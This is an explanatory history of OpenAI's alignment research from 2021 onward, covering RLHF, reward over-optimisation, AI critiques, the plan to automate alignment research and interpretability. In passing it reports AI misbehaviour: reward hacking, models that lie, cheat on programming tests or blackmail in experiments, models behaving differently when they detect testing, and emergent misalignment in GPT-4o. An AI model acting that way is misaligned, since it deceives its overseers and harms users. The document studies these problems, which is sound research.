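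Hilton went much further in a March 2026 note on the post. He wrote that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He warned readers that the company and its leaders had a "strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth". He still roughly endorsed his May 2024 assessment of whether the claims had been accurate in 2022, although his views had become somewhat more negative. He did not withdraw the figure of four out of seven, but his warning is relevant to the reassurance that readers got alongside it in 2022, when the post also described OpenAI as a great place to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster).

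### Thirty alignment researchers, or seven

Hilton estimated that by August 2022 OpenAI had about 100 people in capabilities research, 30 in alignment and 15 in policy research. Researchers made up around half the organisation. On those figures, alignment had about a fifth of the researchers and a tenth of all staff.

Alignment research had clearly grown by more than the one or two hires Christiano had been hoping for, but the figures of seven and thirty people don't show by how much. The seven were all on one team, while the thirty came from a loose sorting of researchers across the company, and Hilton noted that people on different teams often worked together. He also gave no earlier figure for capabilities research, so we can't tell whether alignment had gained ground on it.

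Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked with Leike at OpenAI, gave a figure in 2023 that seems to contradict this. In an essay arguing that far too few people were working on alignment, he wrote that OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people, in a company of about 400. As he understood it, OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but could find few good ones who focused on the problem.

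The figures are compatible because OpenAI had divided the work between two teams, practical alignment and scalable alignment. Practical alignment grew out of the Reflection team's attempts to use RLHF in products. Lowe came to lead that effort, and it split off as a separate team. Scalable alignment stayed closer to Leike's own research. Hilton wrote that the two teams worked closely together. The InstructGPT paper lists Leike and Lowe last, a place usually given to the people in charge, so Leike was evidently involved in the practical side as well.

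Hilton's figure of thirty covers both kinds of work, while Aschenbrenner's figure of seven covers only scalable alignment. If both are roughly right, about three quarters of OpenAI's alignment researchers were working on something else. In the autumn of 2020, Christiano's team of seven was putting three to four fifths of its effort into scalable alignment, depending on whether its conceptual work is included. That is the work of four to six people. Scalable alignment had therefore gained perhaps one to three people in more than two years, while alignment as a whole had grown far more.

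This arithmetic is rough because the two estimates are approximate and some months apart, and people on the practical team may have spent time on scalable problems. The result still fits the wider pattern after the split, when OpenAI built much of its new safety work around the product.

Whether that was a poor use of the new staff depends on how much practice with today's models will help with much more capable ones. Christiano's argument about doing a good job at the critical moment supports the practical team's approach. He also thought RLHF was a necessary first step, because researchers could hardly study its deeper failures before anyone had built it. In 2023 he still considered recursive reward modelling and debate, which both build directly on RLHF, plausible ways to align systems mildly smarter than people.

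Aschenbrenner objected that RLHF needs people who can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model proposes a business plan too complicated for anyone to check for illegal steps, more comparisons from the same people won't help. He too wanted experiments on real models, but ones aimed at that difficulty. The two men disagreed less about what to study than about how much small steps would achieve. Seven people seems too few on either view, since even Christiano had put most of his team on the harder problem. Hilton thought OpenAI should focus more on alignment, believing that more work on it, particularly on scalable alignment, would do significantly more good than more work on capabilities.

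Leike was the most important hire. William Saunders, one of the scalable team's early recruits, joined in 2021. In *William S's Shortform*, he describes working on critiques, in which one language model points out mistakes in another's output. He later managed a team of four. Replying to Hilton, Lempel mentioned two other newcomers who cared about alignment, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but they had joined the policy side.

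Hilton reported that Sutskever had recently switched to spending half his time on safety. He cited this and recent company meetings, where OpenAI's leaders had stressed the need to expand safety work over time, as evidence that they took existential risk seriously. Half of one person's time adds little to a group of thirty, but as chief scientist Sutskever could argue for staff and computing power in a way that a team leader usually can't.

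In July 2023 OpenAI put Sutskever and Leike in charge of the new Superalignment team, whose goal was to align AI much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He had led alignment research at OpenAI for more than three years, longer than Irving and Christiano had combined.

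## What the new alignment team worked on

Jan Leike's team inherited two lines of work from Paul Christiano: RLHF, which was nearly ready for OpenAI's products, and the idea of using AI systems to help people judge work they can't judge alone. Researchers on or close to the team published five papers on these subjects between September 2021 and October 2022. In 2022 Leike also set out a more ambitious aim, to build AI that could do alignment research itself.

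### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the human feedback. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
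2. For another 33,000 or so, contractors ranked several answers that models had written. A reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

Ranking is a cheap way to collect comparisons. A contractor who puts four answers in order has compared six pairs, and one who orders nine has compared 36. For each pair, the reward model's error, or loss, is

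loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, so applying it to the difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other.

Suppose a customer asks how the tides work, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer A. If the contractor chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training will raise B's score and lower A's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

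The third step needs a brake, because the language model may drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

reward = r − β log(p/p₀)

In this formula, p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability the model from the first step assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and answer A, which scores 2, has become 20 times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30, which leaves 1.70. A third answer scores only 1.8 but has only doubled in probability, so its penalty is about 0.07, which leaves 1.73. Training therefore slightly favours the third answer.

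The team had used almost the same method in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts. The big change under Leike was the range of tasks, since InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers typed into the API, from brainstorming to rewriting. Most of its training prompts came from those customers.

### What InstructGPT achieved

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

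The test measured how well a model did what a customer asked, so the result doesn't mean that the small model contained more knowledge than the large one. Many of the test prompts also came from people who were already using early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results.

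The effects on safety were more mixed. On tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased. When prompted to produce toxic text, it was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. During training, the researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user and left the question of when a model should refuse for later.

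When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT listed several theories that it attributed to "some experts", then said that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspected that they had caused some of this hedging by telling contractors to reward humility.

RLHF initially made the model worse at some standard language tests. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid any safety method that made their models less capable. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original next-word training into the third step, which worked better than increasing β.

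Training the largest InstructGPT took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI estimated that the human feedback took about 20,000 hours. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks customers cared about, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. That was a good argument for giving the alignment team more resources. It also meant that the team was now improving the product about as directly as anyone at OpenAI, and alignment research became harder to distinguish from capabilities research.

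Ouyang and colleagues were careful to specify whose preferences the model followed. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the prompts came from customers. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned more than its trainers' preferences.

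### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model only approximates what people want, and in the 2020 experiments, optimising too hard against one made the summaries worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out how this decline proceeds as optimisation increases.

Measuring the effect with people would have taken an enormous number of comparisons, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how its gold score changed.

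They tried two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model by the KL divergence, which is the average of the log(p/p₀) term in the penalty above. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

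- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly real quality improves at first, and β (which is unrelated to the strength of the penalty) describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. For best-of-n with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, returns to zero at d = 4 and is negative after that, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gold score peaks at about 150 answers and returns to zero at roughly 24 million.

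The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, though they did not exploit the reward model's mistakes any more than smaller ones did.

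InstructGPT's designers had added the penalty for drift partly to prevent this kind of over-optimisation, but in the new experiments it worked no better than stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their particular settings.

The researchers thought the decline came mainly from the reward model scoring answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the language model will eventually write far too much. OpenAI had seen this happen. The language models were too weak to try to deliberately manipulate the reward model, so the experiments could not cover that case, and the researchers advised caution in extending their curves to stronger systems. They also could not measure the gap between what contractors choose and what people really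 want.

Some newer methods train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, which suggests that the general shape is better established than the exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) pointed out that the 2022 experiments had produced no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

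### AI help for human judges

Improving a reward model doesn't help if the people training it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Three of the five papers concern this problem, and the earliest of them completed the test case that Christiano's team had chosen in 2020.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into pieces. The model summarised each piece, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Contractors judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries it was based on, so they could give feedback without reading the novel. The researchers estimated that collecting data from people who had read each book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

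For the final test, contractors did read the books, 40 popular titles published in 2020. They gave more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent a score of 5. On average, the summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and many read like lists of events. When the model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, it reported a marriage proposal.

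That mistake illustrates the main doubt about the method, which is whether people can judge a large task by judging its parts. A detail early in a detective story may matter only because of the ending, and the summary of its chapter will probably have left it out. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of Christiano's idea, deciding how to break up a problem, because a fixed program did that instead of the model. Wu and colleagues found training at the upper levels difficult, and models trained on the whole tree of summaries did no better than those trained on only its first branch.

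In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues tried to make factual answers easier to check. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser that let it search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. It then wrote an answer citing those passages, so that a contractor could check a claim against its source without repeating the research. The training used about 6,000 demonstrations of people browsing and 21,500 comparisons between answers.

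The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, 75 percent of its answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Its references are a limited check on accuracy because the model chooses which passages to quote, and a contractor who reads only those may miss contradicting evidence.

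In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a model look for mistakes in summaries. In one example, a model's summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. When contractors were asked to list the flaws in summaries, those who were shown eight of the model's critiques found about 50 percent more than those who were shown none.

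Contractors who had the model's help might simply have been accepting whatever it suggested. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries, each with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Contractors with help found the flaw 45 percent of the time, and those without help found it 27 percent of the time. The share of valid criticisms was about the same in both groups, at 71 and 73 percent. This is the strongest evidence in the five papers that AI help can improve human judgment, although the model's critiques were still less useful than those written by people.

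Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. They took two answers from the same model and picked the better one in two ways. In the first, the model estimated whether each answer was flawed. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer and a person judged whether the criticism was valid and serious. Selecting by the model's own estimates produced better answers, so the model was detecting some problems it did not put into words. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers saw no clear sign of this gap closing. The gap is a serious weakness for a plan that relies on AI systems to warn people about flaws, though there is no suggestion that the models were hiding anything.

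In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether the help worked because they could find the right answer with enough effort, by reading the book or asking the person who planted the flaw. They had no such check for the tasks that motivated the research, which nobody can judge.

### How much came from the old team

The names on the papers give a rough idea of how long the old team's influence lasted. In the table, "the Reflection team" means the seven people marked as its members in the 2020 summarisation paper.

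| Paper | Published | Authors | Of these, from the Reflection team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, on books | September 2021 | 7 | 6 |
| Nakano and colleagues, on web browsing | December 2021 | 18 | 2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, on InstructGPT | March 2022 | 20 | 4 |
| Saunders and colleagues, on critiques | June 2022 | 7 | 2 |
| Gao and colleagues, on over-optimisation | October 2022 | 3 | 0 |

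The old team did almost all the work on the book project, and Leike was the only new author. A note in the paper credits him and Christiano with managing the team. After that, the continuity came mostly from Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, who co-wrote each of the first four papers.

The table understates what OpenAI owed to people who had left, because it doesn't count ideas. In its acknowledgments, WebGPT credits Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual mistakes. The table also leaves out researchers from elsewhere in OpenAI who had been there before the split, such as co-founder John Schulman, who worked on three of the papers. The new team spent much of its first two years finishing and testing ideas it had inherited, with a growing share of new people.

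### The plan to automate alignment research

On 24 August 2022 Leike, Schulman and Wu set out the team's approach on OpenAI's website. Two of its three parts were familiar: training AI with human feedback, and training AI to help people evaluate other AI. The third was to train AI to do alignment research.

OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. So it proposed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on the problem than people, and to use that system to help align its successors. People would increasingly review research instead of producing it, and eventually hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor".

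Leike had described the same goal earlier that year as a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, borrowing a start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP would need to be good at one kind of research and trustworthy enough for people to use the results, but it would not have to be perfectly aligned or better than people at everything. Leike thought that a shortage of talented researchers was holding the field back, and that automation would let a company make progress by adding computing power instead of researchers.

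Leike's plan broke with Christiano's programme more than anything in the five papers did. Christiano had also wanted AI to help people supervise AI, but he expected people to do the conceptual work, and he left OpenAI to do more of it himself. Under Leike's plan, machines could produce any fundamentally new ideas about alignment, and people would only need to recognise the good ones.

Leike defended the approach in a post of 5 December 2022, whose opening appears in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. He found the way AI had developed encouraging. A few years earlier, the most likely route to AGI had seemed to be programs that learned from scratch to win games and learned little about human values, whereas language models had already learned a great deal about people from their writing. He also argued that the goal was modest, that the team could measure its progress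 and improve step by step, and that language models would become capable enough to do useful research.

Leike's remaining reason was the assumption behind his 2018 work on reward modelling, that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. He believed this was also true of alignment research, and much of the plan depends on that claim. He was still making it in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that it was why he expected so much from automation.

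OpenAI listed several weaknesses in the plan. Small biases in an AI assistant could grow when people used it to evaluate other systems. Lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over if AI changed abruptly. The least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use. OpenAI also said it was "currently underinvested" in robustness and interpretability. Chris Olah had led its interpretability work until the split.

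### Objections and replies

Critics outside the company worried that an AI able to do alignment research would also speed up capabilities research. Writing code, running experiments and reading the results make up much of the daily work in both fields. A company facing commercial competition would be tempted to use such an AI mostly to build stronger models, and OpenAI already had about three times as many people working on capabilities as on alignment.

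Leike accepted that a system close to his MVP might advance AI faster than it advanced alignment. But he argued that machine-learning research would be automated anyway, so working on the MVP would probably not change the overall pace. He also thought that capabilities progress depended more on computing power than on research ideas, so alignment might gain more from automation. Once machines did the research, he argued, managers could move computing power from capabilities to alignment, which would be easier than persuading people to stop work that excited them.

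The last point is true, but it describes only what a company could do. In its August statement, OpenAI did not commit to doing it or say when it would slow capabilities research to let alignment catch up. If automation was inevitable, OpenAI had a reason to prepare for it, but that did not make alignment likely to keep pace.

A deeper objection was that RLHF teaches a model to produce what people approve of, so it will reward a good alignment proposal and a convincing bad one equally if people can't tell them apart. Some critics argued that far more proposals look right than are right, so a search for the most convincing proposal will usually turn up a wrong one.

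Supporters of the plan answered that the same objection would apply to human proposals, yet human researchers still make progress. In mathematics and computer science, checking an idea is often much easier than having it. Leike added that if people could not recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they would not adopt good human proposals either. The critics replied that people can take into account what they know about how a human colleague thinks and what the colleague is trying to do, but may not be able to do this with a machine.

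The over-optimisation results are relevant to this dispute. When Leike explained the MVP, he asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model, and then the best of a million, which is best-of-n sampling with a human judge. Gao and colleagues found that such a search helps at first but then does harm, as it begins to select for the judge's mistakes. Expert reviewers can think for longer than a reward model and can use critiques, so a larger search might still help when they are the judges. But the result suggests that producing more ideas is useful only up to a point, and that effort is better spent on improving the judge. The team's work on critiques fits that conclusion well.

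Other critics said the plan had no way to detect a model that behaved well only because it was being watched. InstructGPT's results are little evidence either way, since a deceptive model would score well on the same tests. Leike did write in December that the burden of proof is "always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned", but neither he nor OpenAI had yet explained what evidence would meet this demanding standard.

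### What became of the approach by 2026

RLHF outlasted the models it was designed for. At a research meeting in December 2025, a speaker said that no law required developers to use it, but that they would be at a disadvantage if they didn't (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*). InstructGPT itself is now of historical interest, and developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, much of it aimed at reasoning and long tasks.

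Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviewed the approach in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He had been nervous early in 2025 because the first models with a lot of this new training lied, cheated on programming tests and were often willing to blackmail people in experiments. By the end of that year he was more optimistic than ever. Fairly simple changes to the training data had nearly eliminated some of the worst behaviour in Anthropic's newer models, and he thought models from OpenAI and Google had improved too.

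Leike's evidence came mostly from automated auditing, which resembles the team's earlier work on critiques. One AI system tries to get a model to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, and another judges the result. Leike called this the best measure available, though "very imperfect". A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, but he believed this explained only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

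Automated research, one of the three parts of the 2022 plan, had come surprisingly far. Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing almost all the alignment researchers' code and could run many standard experiments mostly by itself. In an informal poll, managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike thought an AI researcher as good as a human was "in sight".

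Efforts to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone had gone less well. Leike wrote that alignment was still "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. His team had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer and had made little progress on them. He hoped to get around this by focusing on research whose results can be measured. That may be enough to automate much of the work, but the original plan depended on people being able to judge whether a new alignment idea is sound, which is itself a difficult task with no clear right answer.

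A reader replied with an objection that the 2022 debate had mostly missed. Human science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes. If copies of one model, or a few similar models, do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake and fail to notice it in one another's work. Leike's suggestion that models replicate their most interesting results many times would not help much with an error they all share.

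Other assessments agree that current models behave fairly well and that the hardest problem is still ahead. One is *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes another researcher, Greenblatt, who thinks the danger depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it.

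The worry about capabilities has also proved reasonable. Leike wrote in January 2026 that AI had begun to automate AI research in general and that capabilities might soon improve much faster as a result. He warned that this could leave little time to work out how to align systems smarter than people.

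## Interpretability research: stopped, then restarted

OpenAI had a new head of alignment in the same month that Paul Christiano left, but most of its interpretability research stopped after Chris Olah left. The company published no large interpretability project for about two years.

### How Olah's group read a circuit

In 2020 the group, known as the Clarity team, was studying InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. A neuron is a unit that turns its inputs into one number, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two neurons. The team planned to go through the network neuron by neuron and work out what each one did. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that networks contain features people can understand, such as curves or floppy ears, and that weights join these features into circuits. They also suspected that similar circuits form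 in different networks, but said their evidence was only anecdotal.

Their best example was a neuron that responds to curves of a certain size and orientation. It gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Between each of these and the later neuron is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in a small patch of the image. A positive weight means that a curve at that position makes the later neuron more active, and a negative weight means that it makes the neuron less active. To read the circuit, the researchers looked at the grids:

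1. For an earlier detector with the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron is therefore adding up short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one.
2. For an earlier detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along that curve are negative, so a bend in the wrong direction counts against.
3. To check this reading, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to the same recipe. The handmade version behaved much like the original.

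The last step matters most, because building a working copy of a neuron from an explanation is much harder than coming up with a plausible explanation. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) gives the full account. Even so, the group did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original neuron.

The group also wanted others to be able to check its claims. OpenAI's *Microscope* was a public collection of images showing what the neurons in several well-known vision models respond to. If someone claimed that a car detector was made from a wheel detector and a window detector, a sceptic could look up all three in seconds. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* dates *Microscope* to April 2020.

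InceptionV1's car detector was a neuron in one layer that responded to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread this information over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it saved neurons, since the network can usually tell cars and dogs apart as long as they don't appear together. But it makes circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections to sort out. The group hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks that did not mix them. OpenAI tried both after Olah left.

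### Who stayed, and what they published in early 2021

*Zoom In* opened a series of nine articles called Circuits in the online journal Distill. Five came out in 2021, ending with *Weight Banding* on 8 April. Members of the group published a separate paper on 4 March about CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with text.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that each respond to one concept in both pictures and words. Gabriel Goh led the research and, with Michael Petrov, found the first example, a "Spider-Man" neuron. Fortune (2021) reported that OpenAI compared the result to a 2005 study that had found neurons in the human brain that fire for one very specific image or concept. Alec Radford noticed that CLIP had learned to read and was using text to classify images, so he suggested trying to fool it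 with misleading words in the picture. Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked.

The affiliations on the paper show roughly who was left at OpenAI. Six people wrote *Zoom In*, and Goh and colleagues list three of them at OpenAI in March 2021: Goh, Petrov and Nick Cammarata. They list Shan Carter at Observable, a software company, and give no affiliation for Olah or Ludwig Schubert. Voss, who had been on the Reflection team and worked on several of the Circuits articles, was also still at OpenAI.

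Most of the work in these papers had probably begun before Olah left, so they don't show that the group survived. Olah helped to frame the CLIP paper, wrote part of it and mentored everyone on the team, and he is also an author of *Weight Banding*. Distill called the Circuits series a living document and told readers to expect more articles, but none followed *Weight Banding*. OpenAI's next major interpretability paper came 25 months later.

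### Why the work stopped

Jacob Hilton wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the Anthropic split. He included this in a list of correct impressions of the company, which he meant to be uncontroversial. Since the post mostly defended OpenAI, the claim is about as reliable as an insider's statement can be.

Hilton did not say why the work stopped, and nobody else involved seems to have explained it publicly. The best-supported explanation is that Olah left. He had begun trying to understand neurons through their weights in 2018, built several of the tools and advised the others. Because OpenAI left most research directions to its researchers, a line of research depended heavily on having someone who wanted to lead it. OpenAI still had the technical skill, since Goh and Cammarata had each led a substantial project, but neither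 seems to have rebuilt a programme around that work in 2021 or 2022.

By August 2022, most of Olah's former team members who stayed at OpenAI had moved to other work, which contributed to the research stopping. But it isn't clear why they moved. There is no evidence that managers ordered them to, and they may well have preferred to.

Another possibility is that the remaining leaders thought other research mattered more. Jan Leike's programme centred on language models, OpenAI's main product, while the Circuits articles were about image classifiers. But in its alignment plan from the same month as Hilton's post, OpenAI admitted to underinvesting in interpretability, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had decided against the research. The leaders' priorities can only be guessed at, but the plan is consistent with a company that valued interpretability and didn't consider it urgent enough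 to find a new leader.

### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

The alignment team restarted interpretability research with help from Cammarata, a former colleague of Olah's. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Cammarata in its contributions statement with the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. William Saunders and Jeff Wu led the project. Saunders was by then OpenAI's interpretability team manager, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. The contributions statement also credits Leo Gao and Wu with building the "initial core internal infrastructure for doing interpretability", so the new group apparently inherited few tools for this work.

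Only two of the ten authors, Cammarata and Goh, had belonged to Olah's group, and Goh's part was small. The authors thanked Olah and Anthropic's interpretability team for advice.

Inspecting neurons by hand had been slow for InceptionV1 and was hopeless for models with tens of billions of parameters. The new method automated the job, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain in notes for a class:

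1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each word or part of a word. It writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be at each point in a passage.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The closer they match, the higher the score, up to a maximum of 1.

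The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and the method worked less well on larger models.

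Even a high-scoring explanation could be wrong. One neuron responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because it included all the right cases and the wrong ones did little to lower the score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations independently and found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no sign that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied.

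OpenAI presented the project as part of its plan to automate alignment research, and hoped that better models would write better explanations. Explanations from more capable models scored higher. But a better model still can't give a simple explanation of a neuron with several unrelated meanings, which was the problem Olah's group had run into in 2020.

### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

The next project tried to explain the features found by sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to split a model's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This is a way to separate features that overlap in the model's activations, an overlap known as superposition.

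A toy example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but stores three concepts, each as a direction: dogs as (1, 0), trees as (0, 1) and cars as (0.6, 0.8). A sentence about cars produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). Both neurons are active, and neither of them means "car". The autoencoder then does the following:

1. It multiplies the activations by each direction and adds up the results, which gives 1.2 for dogs, 1.6 for trees and 2.0 for cars.
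2. It keeps the highest k numbers and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1, only cars remain.
3. It rebuilds the activations from what is left: 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect match.

In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand, so the autoencoder has to learn them. Training minimises the squared distance between the original activations x and the rebuilt ones x̂:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

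Researchers then find out what each feature means by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Earlier autoencoders had usually kept most features inactive by penalizing their total size, which also shrank the features that were supposed to be active. The team instead kept only the k most active features for each input, which avoids this shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly. Some features "die" during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Up to 90 percent died without countermeasures, but only 7 percent did when the team used better starting values and added a training term that put dead features back to use.

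One of the features responded to phrases about things, and especially people, being flawed. Many others had no clear pattern. To measure how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder had captured, the researchers replaced the activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how well the model still predicted text. By the usual measure, which compares the result with removing the activations, the autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the performance. But removing them damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred a stricter comparison, in which GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. A complete map of the model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features, according to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024).

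By then, the interpretability group had become part of the Superalignment team. It had also built *Transformer Debugger*, a tool that combined autoencoders with automatic explanations and let researchers alter parts of a small model to see what changed. When the GPT-4 paper came out on 6 June 2024, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both authors, had just left OpenAI. The acknowledgments thank David Farhi for supporting the work after they left.

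Wu and Saunders left too. By September 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed Wu at Anthropic and Saunders at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In class notes from December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht described the OpenAI interpretability team behind the neuron paper as "departed but not forgotten". They were partly right, since both leaders of the restart had left or were about to leave, but this time several of the leaders' colleagues stayed and kept publishing.

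### Persona features

In 2025 the autoencoders helped explain a worrying result. Researchers outside OpenAI had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training it on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

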